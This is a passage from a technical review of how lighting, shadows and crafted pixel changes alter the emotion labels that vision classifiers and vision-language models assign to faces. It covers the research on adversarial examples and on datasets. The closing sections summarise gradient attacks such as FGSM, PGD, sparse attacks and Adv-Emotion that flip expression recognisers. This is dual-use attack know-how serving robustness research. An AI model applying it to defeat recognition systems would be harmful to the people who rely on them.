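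Light can change the expression people see on a Noh mask, a carved wooden mask used in traditional Japanese musical drama, even though its features cannot move. In *Shadows Alter Facial Expressions of Noh Masks*, Kawai, Miyata and colleagues (2013) digitally gave four neutral masks happy and sad expressions, extracted the shadows from those versions, and laid them over the neutral originals. Fifty-nine people then judged each picture as happy or sad. Shadows from the sad versions made all four masks look sadder. Shadows from the happy versions made two look happier, while the other two already looked happy to nearly everyone. People's judgments depended more on which mask they saw than on the shadows.

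A second experiment, with 60 new participants, used shadows from one mask photographed at different tilts. When laid over a front view of the mask, shadows from an upward tilt made it look sad, and those from a downward tilt made it look happier. British and Japanese viewers had judged physically tilted masks the same way in earlier experiments. *The Mysterious Noh Mask* describes the opposite convention on stage, where the mask is tilted up for happiness and down for sadness. Kawai and colleagues suggest that a downward tilt makes the corners of the mouth appear to rise.

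Participants in these experiments had to choose between two emotions, and the shadows on the carved wood were simplified, so the size of the effect may differ on living faces. There is some evidence that the effect occurs on them too. Kawai and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Oda in which neutral human faces looked angrier and more disgusted when lit from above or from the side than from the front. Side light can also alter other judgements. *Depth Structure from Asymmetric Shading Supports Face Discrimination* found that uneven shading taken from a woman's or a man's face changed which sex people saw in a blended face.

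Darkness alone seems to matter less. In *Faces in the dark*, average anger ratings were 5.34 in the dark condition and 5.22 in the light one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Ratings of angry and happy faces differed by 4.4 points on the same scale.

### What a fair test on faces must include

A fair test of an emotion recogniser needs new human ratings of the altered faces. Suppose a recogniser labels 100 faces correctly, and relighting them changes its answer on 40. New observers choose the same new label as the recogniser for 15 of those 40, so only 25 are errors. The observers also relabel 10 faces on which the recogniser kept its old answer, which brings the total to 35 errors. Scoring against the old labels would give 40 errors, wrongly counting the 15 answers that match the new ratings and missing the 10 errors on faces where the recogniser kept its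 old answer.

Observers should also rate the original faces again, because the most common label can differ between groups of observers. If it changes for 8% of the untouched faces, the same rate after relighting is no evidence that the light mattered. Each observer should see only one version of each face, so that memory of the other doesn't influence the answer. Observers should choose the expression before they are asked whether the picture looks altered, since looking for signs of editing could affect how they read the face.

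Small pixel changes need the same check, particularly for faces on which observers are almost evenly divided, because a shift from 49% to 51% is enough to change the most common label. Veerabadran and colleagues used images of animals and objects, and they leave open whether perturbations can also sway judgements of emotion.

Few suitable photographs exist. Among the laboratory expression databases that *UIBVFEDPlus-Light* reviews, only Multi-PIE deliberately varies the lighting, with 18 lighting arrangements and 15 cameras. A fair test with its pictures would still need observers to label each expression separately under each lighting arrangement.

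## Why classifiers depend on cues that people ignore

In tests by Veerabadran and colleagues, perturbations of 2/255 affected people's choices only slightly but strongly affected a network's. The network must be using information in those pixels that people barely use. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism. The causes of errors under unusual lighting and colour are easier to find.

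### Many dimensions

The linear explanation, in which many tiny aligned changes add up, explains why crafted patterns fool classifiers more than random ones do, but not why networks are fragile in the first place. Suppose someone enlarges an image by turning each pixel into four identical ones, and the classifier gives each copy the original weight. An attacker can now move a logit four times as far, but the gap between the top two logits is also four times as wide, so the image is no easier to attack. Fragility depends on how large the weights are compared with the gaps between the labels' logits in ordinary images. The linear explanation doesn't show why training produces weights that are so large relative to those gaps.

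In a deep network, the calculation also holds only for inputs close to a given image. Adversarial training makes networks more robust without reducing the number of inputs.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that doesn't assume linearity. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a label, such as "cat", with a probability above 90%. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is that confident. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill:

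d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the samples along direction i. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the rest, d is 3.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of one class filled about 10 of them, but the region of images that an ordinary network classified as "cat" filled about 3,060. For CLIP, the regions of images that matched a text prompt filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, even when the prompt was gibberish. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is probably close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, although the most robust network's regions still had about 250.

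The correlation is consistent with the explanation, but the measurement is partly circular. The search starts from random noise, which already varies in every direction, and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high. If a network is easy to fool, the noise hardly has to change, so the samples stay almost as spread out as at the start. The high dimension could then result from fragility rather than cause it.

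### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training images. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that reliably go with the correct label, and that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use them. A feature, in their terms, is any number computed from an image. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

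E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes only the first test is useful but fragile, because it predicts the label on ordinary images but an attacker can reverse it. To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

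1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong label, such as "frog".
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier answer "frog".
4. Save the altered image with the label "frog". People still see a dog.
5. Repeat this for the whole training set, then train a new classifier on the altered images alone.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

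In one version, each image got a random wrong label. In the other, every image in a class got the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". The researchers also ran both versions on a restricted form of ImageNet with fewer labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
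| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-label result is more striking, because a classifier that had learned what dogs look like would call every test dog a "frog" and score close to zero. The classifier in the experiment could only have learned the correct labels from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

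A companion experiment removed the fragile features. For each training image, the researchers altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same internal features for both. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on these altered pictures had substantial accuracy on adversarially perturbed images. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, the resulting classifier had almost no accuracy on perturbed images. The pictures in both sets had the same number of pixels, so input dimension alone can't explain the difference.

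### Replies to the experiment

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two commenters who were initially sceptical, Goh and Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling result.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. He trained a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. After training on the random-label set, it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so that set's perturbations contained some robust information. After training on the fixed-label set, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label set is therefore better evidence for fragile features, even though classifiers trained on it are less accurate.

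*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels even when the images haven't been perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace concludes that the labels pass on what the first network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this is their own point, since a network can pass on only the features it has. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass as a "frog", and the new network will learn the same association. But people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels isn't in itself evidence of invisible features.

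The most serious challenge came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. With a budget of 8/255, they fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new classifier's accuracy was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit flaws in a single network and contain no useful pattern.

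He also built a task with no fragile features by any reasonable definition. The images were all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. It had been robust after one pass through the data, so memorising the wrong labels probably made it fragile. This could matter for emotion recognition because annotators often disagree on expression labels, though real faces are far more complicated than these images.

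Ilyas and colleagues accept that such flaws exist. They had argued only that useful but fragile features are one cause of adversarial examples, so these examples will remain even after researchers fix the flaws. Nakkiran's results also support their account of transfer, because a pattern in the data can mislead many networks, while a flaw in one network usually misleads only that one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction and calls the examples that come from network flaws "adversarial bugs".

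Fragile features may also cause errors when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard models, and attributes the difference to these features.

Gorton and Lewis propose a different mechanism, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. The features must then share directions, so small changes to several of them can look like a large change in another. In toy models, they could change robustness by changing superposition, and vice versa. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes fragility in real networks is still incomplete.

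### Texture and shape

Networks may also rely on visible cues to which people give little weight. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four test networks had labelled correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and picked a category. The score was

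shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that matched neither cue did not count. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

ImageNet may encourage this, because a classifier can do well on it without using an object's overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, the patch network's score fell to 10.0%. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs had a shape bias of 81% and was more robust to every distortion tested except blur. However, its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training.

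Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test, which gives one object the texture of another, is skewed towards finding that networks rely on texture. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, and often contains parts of the other object's outline. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape-bias scores about as much as training on repainted photographs did, which supports the point about backgrounds.

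Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the colour. Twenty people and various networks labelled the same 800 pictures. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
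|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The finer shuffle reduced accuracy the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But the treatments weren't equally strong. In a check with very similar settings, smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, while the finer shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape, so the table doesn't show which cue matters more to a given network. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both saw the same pictures. With smoothing, people lost only 2% of their accuracy,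 while the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%.

CLIP comes close to the human results in every column. Training on text may help, but DeiT comes nearly as close without it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer in sentences. Neutral prompts gave results similar to prompts about shape, while prompts about texture changed the answers more. The study included models such as LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL-Chat 1.1, so it doesn't show how the latest chat models behave.

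CLIP uses visible cues in a human-like way, but the attacks on its encoders showed that it is still not robust to small perturbations. Texture bias may help explain errors on repainted or noisy pictures, but a perturbation of 2/255 leaves both the visible texture and the shape almost unchanged.

### Lights and colours missing from the training data

A network's training images strongly affect which cues it uses. When Geirhos and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture but changed the training images, the network's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on datasets from three fields. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on shape, those trained on medical images more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

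The same reasoning applies to lighting. If nearly all the training photographs of an object show it in daylight, a classifier can treat daylight colours as part of the object without making more training errors. The clearest evidence comes from the white-balance experiments in an earlier section, where training on colour-altered copies recovered nearly all the accuracy that AlexNet had lost under wrong camera settings.

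This remedy works because ordinary colour changes have few degrees of freedom. Two numbers describe a uniform shift of hue and saturation, and the face-relighting attack used nine. A few thousand varied examples can cover much of that range. Pixel perturbations have far more degrees of freedom. If each of the 150,528 values in an image can fall by one step, stay the same or rise by one step, there are 3^150,528 possible versions, a number with more than 71,000 digits. Adding random noise to training images covers typical versions but can easily miss the rare ones an attacker looks for. Adversarial training searches for those directly, which takes much more computation.

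The evidence on lighting is weaker than the evidence on colour. SmallNet's gains on well-balanced photographs suggest that colour augmentation can also help by making the training images more varied in general. A cleaner test would be to photograph the same objects under many lamps, then train identical networks on equal numbers of pictures taken under one, five or twenty lamps. If the benefit comes from covering more lighting conditions, accuracy under a new lamp should rise with the number of lamps in training.

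### Does a robust model see as people do?

If machines classify images differently from people because they rely on fragile features, a network that resists small perturbations might classify images as people do. Some evidence supports this. Salvatore and colleagues found that a few samples from the most robust networks were recognisable as dogs, deer and horses, while those from ordinary networks looked like noise.

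Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested the idea with images that robust networks classify differently. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255: ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each pair of networks, a search program adjusted the inputs to an image generator until one network confidently gave one label, such as "lion", and the other confidently gave a different one, such as "race car". The generator kept the images object-like. The researchers selected 1,008 of them, covering eight labels.

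Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. Each person's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each network was tested on images designed to make it disagree with another network, and the networks agreed with people only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

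The two networks compared on each image always disagree, and a person's choice matches exactly one of them, so the average agreement across the four networks has to be 50%. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network reached about 86% agreement.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

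The images came from a generator and lay far outside the 4/255 neighbourhoods in which the networks were trained to be stable. Adversarial training sets no target for such images, so the networks' disagreement with people doesn't mean that the training failed to do what it was designed to do. All 21 networks were adversarially trained, so the study can't show whether ordinary networks would agree with people even less. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which, when a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed, people usually agreed with the robust one. Adversarial training may therefore bring a network's judgements closer to people's without making them match.

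### Which explanation fits which change

Fragile features have the best experimental support as an explanation for why small crafted perturbations fool classifiers, and they also explain why many attacks transfer between networks. Flaws in individual networks explain the attacks that don't transfer. High-dimensional inputs give an attacker more directions to search, but they don't determine how fragile a particular network will be.

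Gaps in the training data better explain errors caused by wrong white balance, unfamiliar lamps and other ordinary shifts, which are large, smooth and often easy to see. Reliance on texture or local shape helps explain errors caused by noise, blur and repainting. Colour or lighting changes chosen by an attacker combine two problems, because the attacker searches for the worst case within a range that the training data may cover poorly.

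A defence against one of these causes can leave a classifier vulnerable to the others. Adversarial training gave almost no protection against Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts. Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on repainted photographs, which made the classifiers more resistant to noise but more sensitive to blur.

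## How a machine reads emotion from a face

Unlike an object classifier, which can work on a whole photograph, an emotion recogniser usually works on a small crop, after other programs have found the face, levelled it and perhaps evened out the lighting. *A Survey on Facial Expression Recognition of Static and Dynamic Emotions* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes feature extraction and the choice of an expression as the next steps. Each program relies on the output of the one before, so bad light or altered pixels can lead to a wrong label even if the last network works perfectly.

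### Finding and levelling the face

A face detector searches the picture and draws a box round each region that scores high enough as a face. Two common detectors, MTCNN and RetinaFace, are neural networks, so a crafted perturbation can lower their scores as it can a classifier's logit. Georgiou and colleagues list extreme blur and covered faces among the ordinary causes of failure. Poor light can also cause detection to fail because it weakens the contrast around the eyes and mouth.

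If the detector misses a face, the system gives it no emotion label. Similarly, Aliyun's service rejected many pictures in the contrast test by Kang and colleagues. Accuracy on the standard expression datasets doesn't include these failures, because every picture in them shows a face that someone has already found.

The next program marks landmarks, such as the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the face to a standard position. Suppose the eyes are 60 pixels apart horizontally and one is 12 pixels lower than the other, a tilt of about 11°. If deep shadow causes the program to place the lower eye another 6 pixels down, it measures a tilt of about 17°. If it levels the face by the eyes alone, it turns the face about 5° too far, and a straight mouth 50 pixels wide ends up with one corner nearly 5 pixels higher than the other. The classifier then receives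 an image of a lopsided mouth, which is typical of contempt. Using more landmarks reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

Some systems also correct the image for lighting. Histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values over the full range, and retinex filtering is designed to separate reflectance from shading. Both can help with a dim face, but Georgiou and colleagues warn that they may erase faint cues and have limited effect on strong colour casts.

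Finally, the program resizes the crop, often to 112 or 224 pixels square. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so it tends to weaken a fine pattern an attacker added to the full photograph, unless the attacker allowed for the resizing.

An invented example shows how the errors add up. In a dim room, a detector misses 100 of 1,000 faces, and the landmark program misaligns 100 of the remaining 900. The classifier correctly labels 720 of the 800 well-aligned faces but only 50 of the 100 misaligned ones. The whole system therefore labels 77% of all the faces correctly, while a test on only the well-aligned faces would give 90%. The real losses at each stage are mostly unknown because, as Georgiou and colleagues found, researchers rarely vary one stage at a time.

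### Labels, muscle movements and scores

A neural network turns the crop into features. Many of these networks first learned to tell people apart and were then trained further on expressions. Some also use the landmarks as a second input. Removing that input from one such network, POSTER, lowered its accuracy on the RAF-DB dataset from 92.05% to 90.51%. In these networks, a misplaced landmark can both tilt the crop and give the network a wrong position.

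Most recognisers then apply softmax to the scores for seven or eight expression labels. Others detect action units, the visible muscle movements numbered in the Facial Action Coding System. Unit 4 lowers the brows, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. The network detects each unit separately, so a shadow that resembles a frown line may cause a false detection of unit 4 without affecting the others. Some networks also use the relations between units, which can spread the error to other units.

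Researchers often score action units by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the network finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For BP4D, a set of laboratory recordings of 41 people, the highest average F1 that Georgiou and colleagues list is 64.7% over 12 action units.

A third type of recogniser gives two scores from −1 to 1. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to excited. The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, compares the recogniser's scores x with the annotators' scores y:

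CCC = 2σₓᵧ / [σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²]

Here μ is a mean, σ² a variance and σₓᵧ the covariance, and a perfect match gives 1. Suppose a recogniser's valence scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and match the annotators' scores exactly, until a dim lamp lowers all the recogniser's scores by 0.3. The ordinary correlation is still 1, but the CCC falls to 0.5 / 0.59, or about 0.85. On AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, the highest CCCs in the review are 0.729 for valence and 0.643 for arousal.

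A small change in the image can switch a label from "fear" to "surprise" while barely changing the valence score. These outputs don't measure what the person feels, and scientists disagree about how much a face can reveal about feelings.

### The datasets behind the accuracy figures

The three standard collections of still pictures are FERPlus (also written FER+), RAF-DB and AffectNet. FERPlus reuses the photographs of an older set, FER-2013, but replaces its single label per face with the votes of ten people. RAF-DB and AffectNet contain colour photographs of people outside the laboratory. The image counts in the table come from Wang and colleagues and from Georgiou and colleagues, and the accuracies are the highest that Georgiou and colleagues list.

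| Dataset | Images | Colour | Labels | Highest accuracy listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERPlus | 35,887 | Greyscale | 8 | 91.62% (2023) |
| RAF-DB | 29,672, of which 15,339 have a basic label | Colour | 7, plus blends such as "happily surprised" | 92.57% (2024 and 2026) |
| AffectNet | About 1 million, of which about 404,000 have labels | Colour | 8, plus valence and arousal | 68.37% with 7 labels (2025), 68.50% with 8 (2020) |

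These accuracies come from papers with different training data and image sizes, so they are not a strict ranking. They suggest that progress has slowed, since the five best results on RAF-DB differ by at most 0.52 percentage points, or about 16 of its 3,068 test pictures.

Neutral and happy faces are common in most public datasets, while fear, disgust and contempt are rare. Overall accuracy can hide errors on the rare expressions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test faces are labelled "fear", and a recogniser is right on half of those and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 92.75%, close to the best result on RAF-DB. AffectNet's seven-label test set has 500 faces per label, so each expression counts equally towards accuracy.

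High accuracy on one dataset also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another. A network called S2D correctly classified 92.21% of RAF-DB's test faces when trained on RAF-DB, but only 76.16% when trained on AffectNet. Its accuracy on AffectNet fell from 66.42% to 47.57% when it was trained on RAF-DB instead of AffectNet. Differences in the photographs and in how annotators used the labels probably both contributed to these drops.

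### When annotators disagree

Label quality also seems to limit accuracy. The best listed result on the official FER-2013 test set is 74.09% with the original labels and 91.62% with the FERPlus votes. Relabelling may not explain the whole gap, because the two results come from different networks and FERPlus has one more label.

For AffectNet, Georgiou and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the pictures that both had labelled. They note that this is similar to the best accuracies of about 68%, which suggests that disagreement limits the scores. But 60.7% is not itself a ceiling. Suppose each annotator independently picks a face's most popular label with probability p and otherwise chooses at random among six others. Their rate of agreement is then

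p² + (1 − p)² / 6

This equals 60.7% when p is about 0.77, so a recogniser that always gave the most popular label would match a single annotator about 77% of the time. Real annotators don't choose at random, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how a recogniser can agree with an annotator more often than a second annotator does.

### Why faces may leave less room for error

Faces labelled "fear" and "surprise" usually both have raised brows, wide eyes and an open mouth. In fear, the brows also tend to draw together and the lips to stretch sideways. If a face 14 cm across fills a crop 112 pixels wide, each pixel spans 1.25 mm. A 4 mm brow movement then shifts the brow by about three pixels, and the error in locating a facial landmark such as the brow can easily be that large.

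Disagreement over labels may also bring faces closer to the decision boundary. If a recogniser reproduces a vote of six for "fear" and four for "surprise", the gap between the two logits is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An object classifier that gives 99% to one label and 1% to another has a gap of about 4.6. The perturbation in the earlier linear example raised a logit by 1.18, which would change the recogniser's answer but not the object classifier's. Real recognisers may produce a gap larger than 0.41 on faces this ambiguous, especially if they were trained on a single label per picture.

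Losing one region of the image may also matter more for reading emotion than for recognising objects. A dog with one ear in shadow can still be recognised by its muzzle, coat and four legs. But if a shadow hides the brows of a fearful face, only the mouth still clearly distinguishes the expression from surprise.

Emotion recognisers are therefore plausibly easier to disturb than object classifiers, but this is still a hypothesis. The nearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, whose attack on photographs of birds and general objects gave mixed results. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training the same network on objects and on expressions, then applying the same perturbations and lighting changes to both.

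### Teeth as a shortcut to happiness

Recognisers can also rely on a visible cue that often goes with an expression but doesn't define it, much as object classifiers can rely on texture. *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested this using visible teeth as the cue. An annotator marked whether teeth were visible in 3,500 AffectNet pictures, 500 for each of seven labels. Ten vision-language models and ViT-FER, a network trained on expressions, then labelled the pictures.

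GPT-4o was the most accurate model, at 52.6%, although the results table lists it as GPT-4o-mini. ViT-FER reached 43.9%, well below the 68% that the best specialised network reached on AffectNet, so it is a weak standard of comparison. Nearly all the models did worse when no teeth were visible. Without visible teeth, average recall over the seven labels fell from 0.56 to 0.45 for GPT-4o and from 0.46 to 0.39 for ViT-FER.

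Teeth were visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces and only 112 of the neutral ones, but also in 329 fearful faces and 309 disgusted ones. Only about 22% of the faces with visible teeth were happy, so a model that labelled every such face as happy would usually be wrong.

GPT-4o also had to report whether it saw teeth, and it was right 69.3% of the time. Its average recall was 0.48 when it correctly reported visible teeth and 0.33 when it reported teeth that were not there. In the latter cases it mostly answered "happiness", and it did so for every surprised face. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model associates teeth with smiling and smiling with happiness.

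The experiment can't establish that order. The prompt put the emotion before the teeth, so GPT-4o may have labelled a face happy and then reported visible teeth to match. The sample answer in the prompt also paired happiness with visible teeth. The other models had a shorter prompt without that example, but the faces with visible teeth may have had stronger expressions, which are easier to label. Editing only the teeth in each photograph would be a better test.

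GPT-4o's reports on the brows, eyes, mouth and other features accounted for 72% of the variation in its valence scores. Raised brows had the largest positive effect, at 0.64, compared with 0.08 for visible teeth. Because the model produced both the reports and the scores, these figures show that its answers were consistent, but not which parts of the picture it used.

### Common words and shuffled frames

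Video adds information that a still picture lacks, such as how long a smile lasts. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models use this information. They took 495 clips from the MAFW dataset, divided equally among 11 labels, and 700 from the DFEW dataset, divided equally among seven. They also shuffled the frames of each clip, which keeps every picture but removes their order. The table gives the average F1 over the labels for two specialised video classifiers and three vision-language models.

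| Model | MAFW | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

According to the paper's abstract, even the most sophisticated vision-language models struggle to beat specialised ones, but Gemini beat both specialised models on DFEW and one of them on MAFW. Shuffling the frames hardly affected the vision-language models, so they seem to treat a clip largely as a collection of still pictures. It hurt the specialised classifiers much more, though part of that drop may be because they had trained on clips in the normal order and the shuffled input was unfamiliar.

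Qwen2.5-VL's F1 improved with more frames up to about five per second, then fell. Agarwal and colleagues then had the model briefly describe the movements between widely spaced frames and used these descriptions as extra input. Its F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.27 on MAFW and from 0.46 to 0.48 on DFEW, so the frames alone had left out some useful information, but adding it closed little of the gap to Gemini.

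The models also did better on emotions with common names. Across the 11 MAFW labels, the correlation between a label's frequency in English books and a model's F1 for that label was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini's F1 was 0.60 for happiness, 0.26 for disappointment and 0.09 for helplessness. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that words that are rare in books are also rare in the training data. But 11 labels is a small sample, and happiness may be easier to see than helplessness.

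The pattern of errors also supports their explanation. Models often labelled disappointment as sadness but seldom labelled sadness as disappointment, whereas simple confusion between similar faces should cause errors in both directions. Further training on about 1,500 clips, with equal numbers for each label, spread the predictions of Qwen2.5-VL and both specialised classifiers more evenly across the labels. If models default to common labels when the evidence is weak, dimming or blurring a face should shift their answers towards labels such as "neutral" and "happiness" rather than scatter them at random. A tester could check this by recording which labels replace the correct ones as the picture gets worse.

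## Crafted image changes that alter the emotion label

Several groups have altered pictures of faces until an emotion recogniser gave a different label. Some were testing the recogniser's security, while others wanted to let people share photographs without software reading their expressions. In most of these experiments, the researchers attacked small networks they had trained themselves, and several of the experiments used fewer than a hundred test faces or clips.

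### Following the gradient on a face

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works on faces as it does on other pictures. In *Deep Learning for Robust Facial Expression Recognition*, Agustin, Purwidiantoro and Rahmadi (2024) trained a small network, MobileNetV2, on CK+, a collection with seven expression labels. They changed each colour value of an example face by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 steps out of 255, and the network's label changed. A larger model that combined three networks also gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

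After the researchers trained MobileNetV2 on stored adversarial examples, it labelled another example face "happy" at a budget of 0.03 (nearly eight steps) but "anger" at 0.04 (about ten steps). On pictures from a different dataset, its labels stayed the same at even larger budgets. These results are for individual pictures, so they show that the attack can work but not how often. FGSM is also a weak attack, so a face that keeps its label at 0.03 might lose it under projected gradient descent (PGD) with the same budget.

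Agustin and colleagues cite a rise in accuracy from 96.95% to 98.81% as evidence that the extra training made the network more resilient, but they do not say which attack, or what limit on the pixel changes, these figures apply to. Both figures may also overstate accuracy on people the network has never seen. The 981 images come from no more than 123 people and the researchers split them at random, so many people probably appear in both the training and test images.

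They also tried changing a single pixel, chosen by random search. This fooled the combined model but not MobileNetV2. The images had 5,625 pixels, so the search could easily have missed one that would have fooled MobileNetV2 too. Li, Li and Shang (2023), in *Adv-Triplet Loss for Sparse Attack on Facial Expression Recognition*, use gradients to choose a few pixels instead, and report better results than several earlier attacks of this kind. Such attacks limit how many pixels change rather than how much each one changes, so the altered pixels may stand out as specks.

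An attacker can also concentrate on the brows, eyes and mouth, as Sun, Wu and colleagues did in a 2021 attack called Adv-Emotion. According to *Lie to Me* (Baia, Biondi and colleagues, 2022), one program finds the face and another makes a saliency map, which marks the parts that matter most to the expression. The attack uses both to strengthen some parts of the gradient and remove others. It then changes the image in repeated steps with momentum, so each step keeps part of the previous direction. The attack needs full access to the recogniser.

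Leaving most of the picture untouched makes an attack weaker. Suppose the marked areas cover a fifth of the pixels and account for 60% of the gradient's total size. In the straight-line approximation, changing only those pixels raises the loss 60% as much as changing the whole picture with the same budget. To make up the difference, the changes would have to be about two-thirds larger, and they would fall in the parts of the face where they are most likely to alter the expression that people see.

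*SRED*, a Queen's University thesis on emotion detection for drivers, also concentrates on these areas. It covers three networks and three datasets, and uses three gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD. In one of the most damaging tests, adversarial examples made with networks whose masks direct attention to parts of the face cut the accuracy of a similarly trained MobileNetV2 on the KDEF dataset from 74.11% to 7.77%, below the 14% or so expected from guessing among seven labels. For this transfer attack, the attacker had to know roughly how the target was trained.

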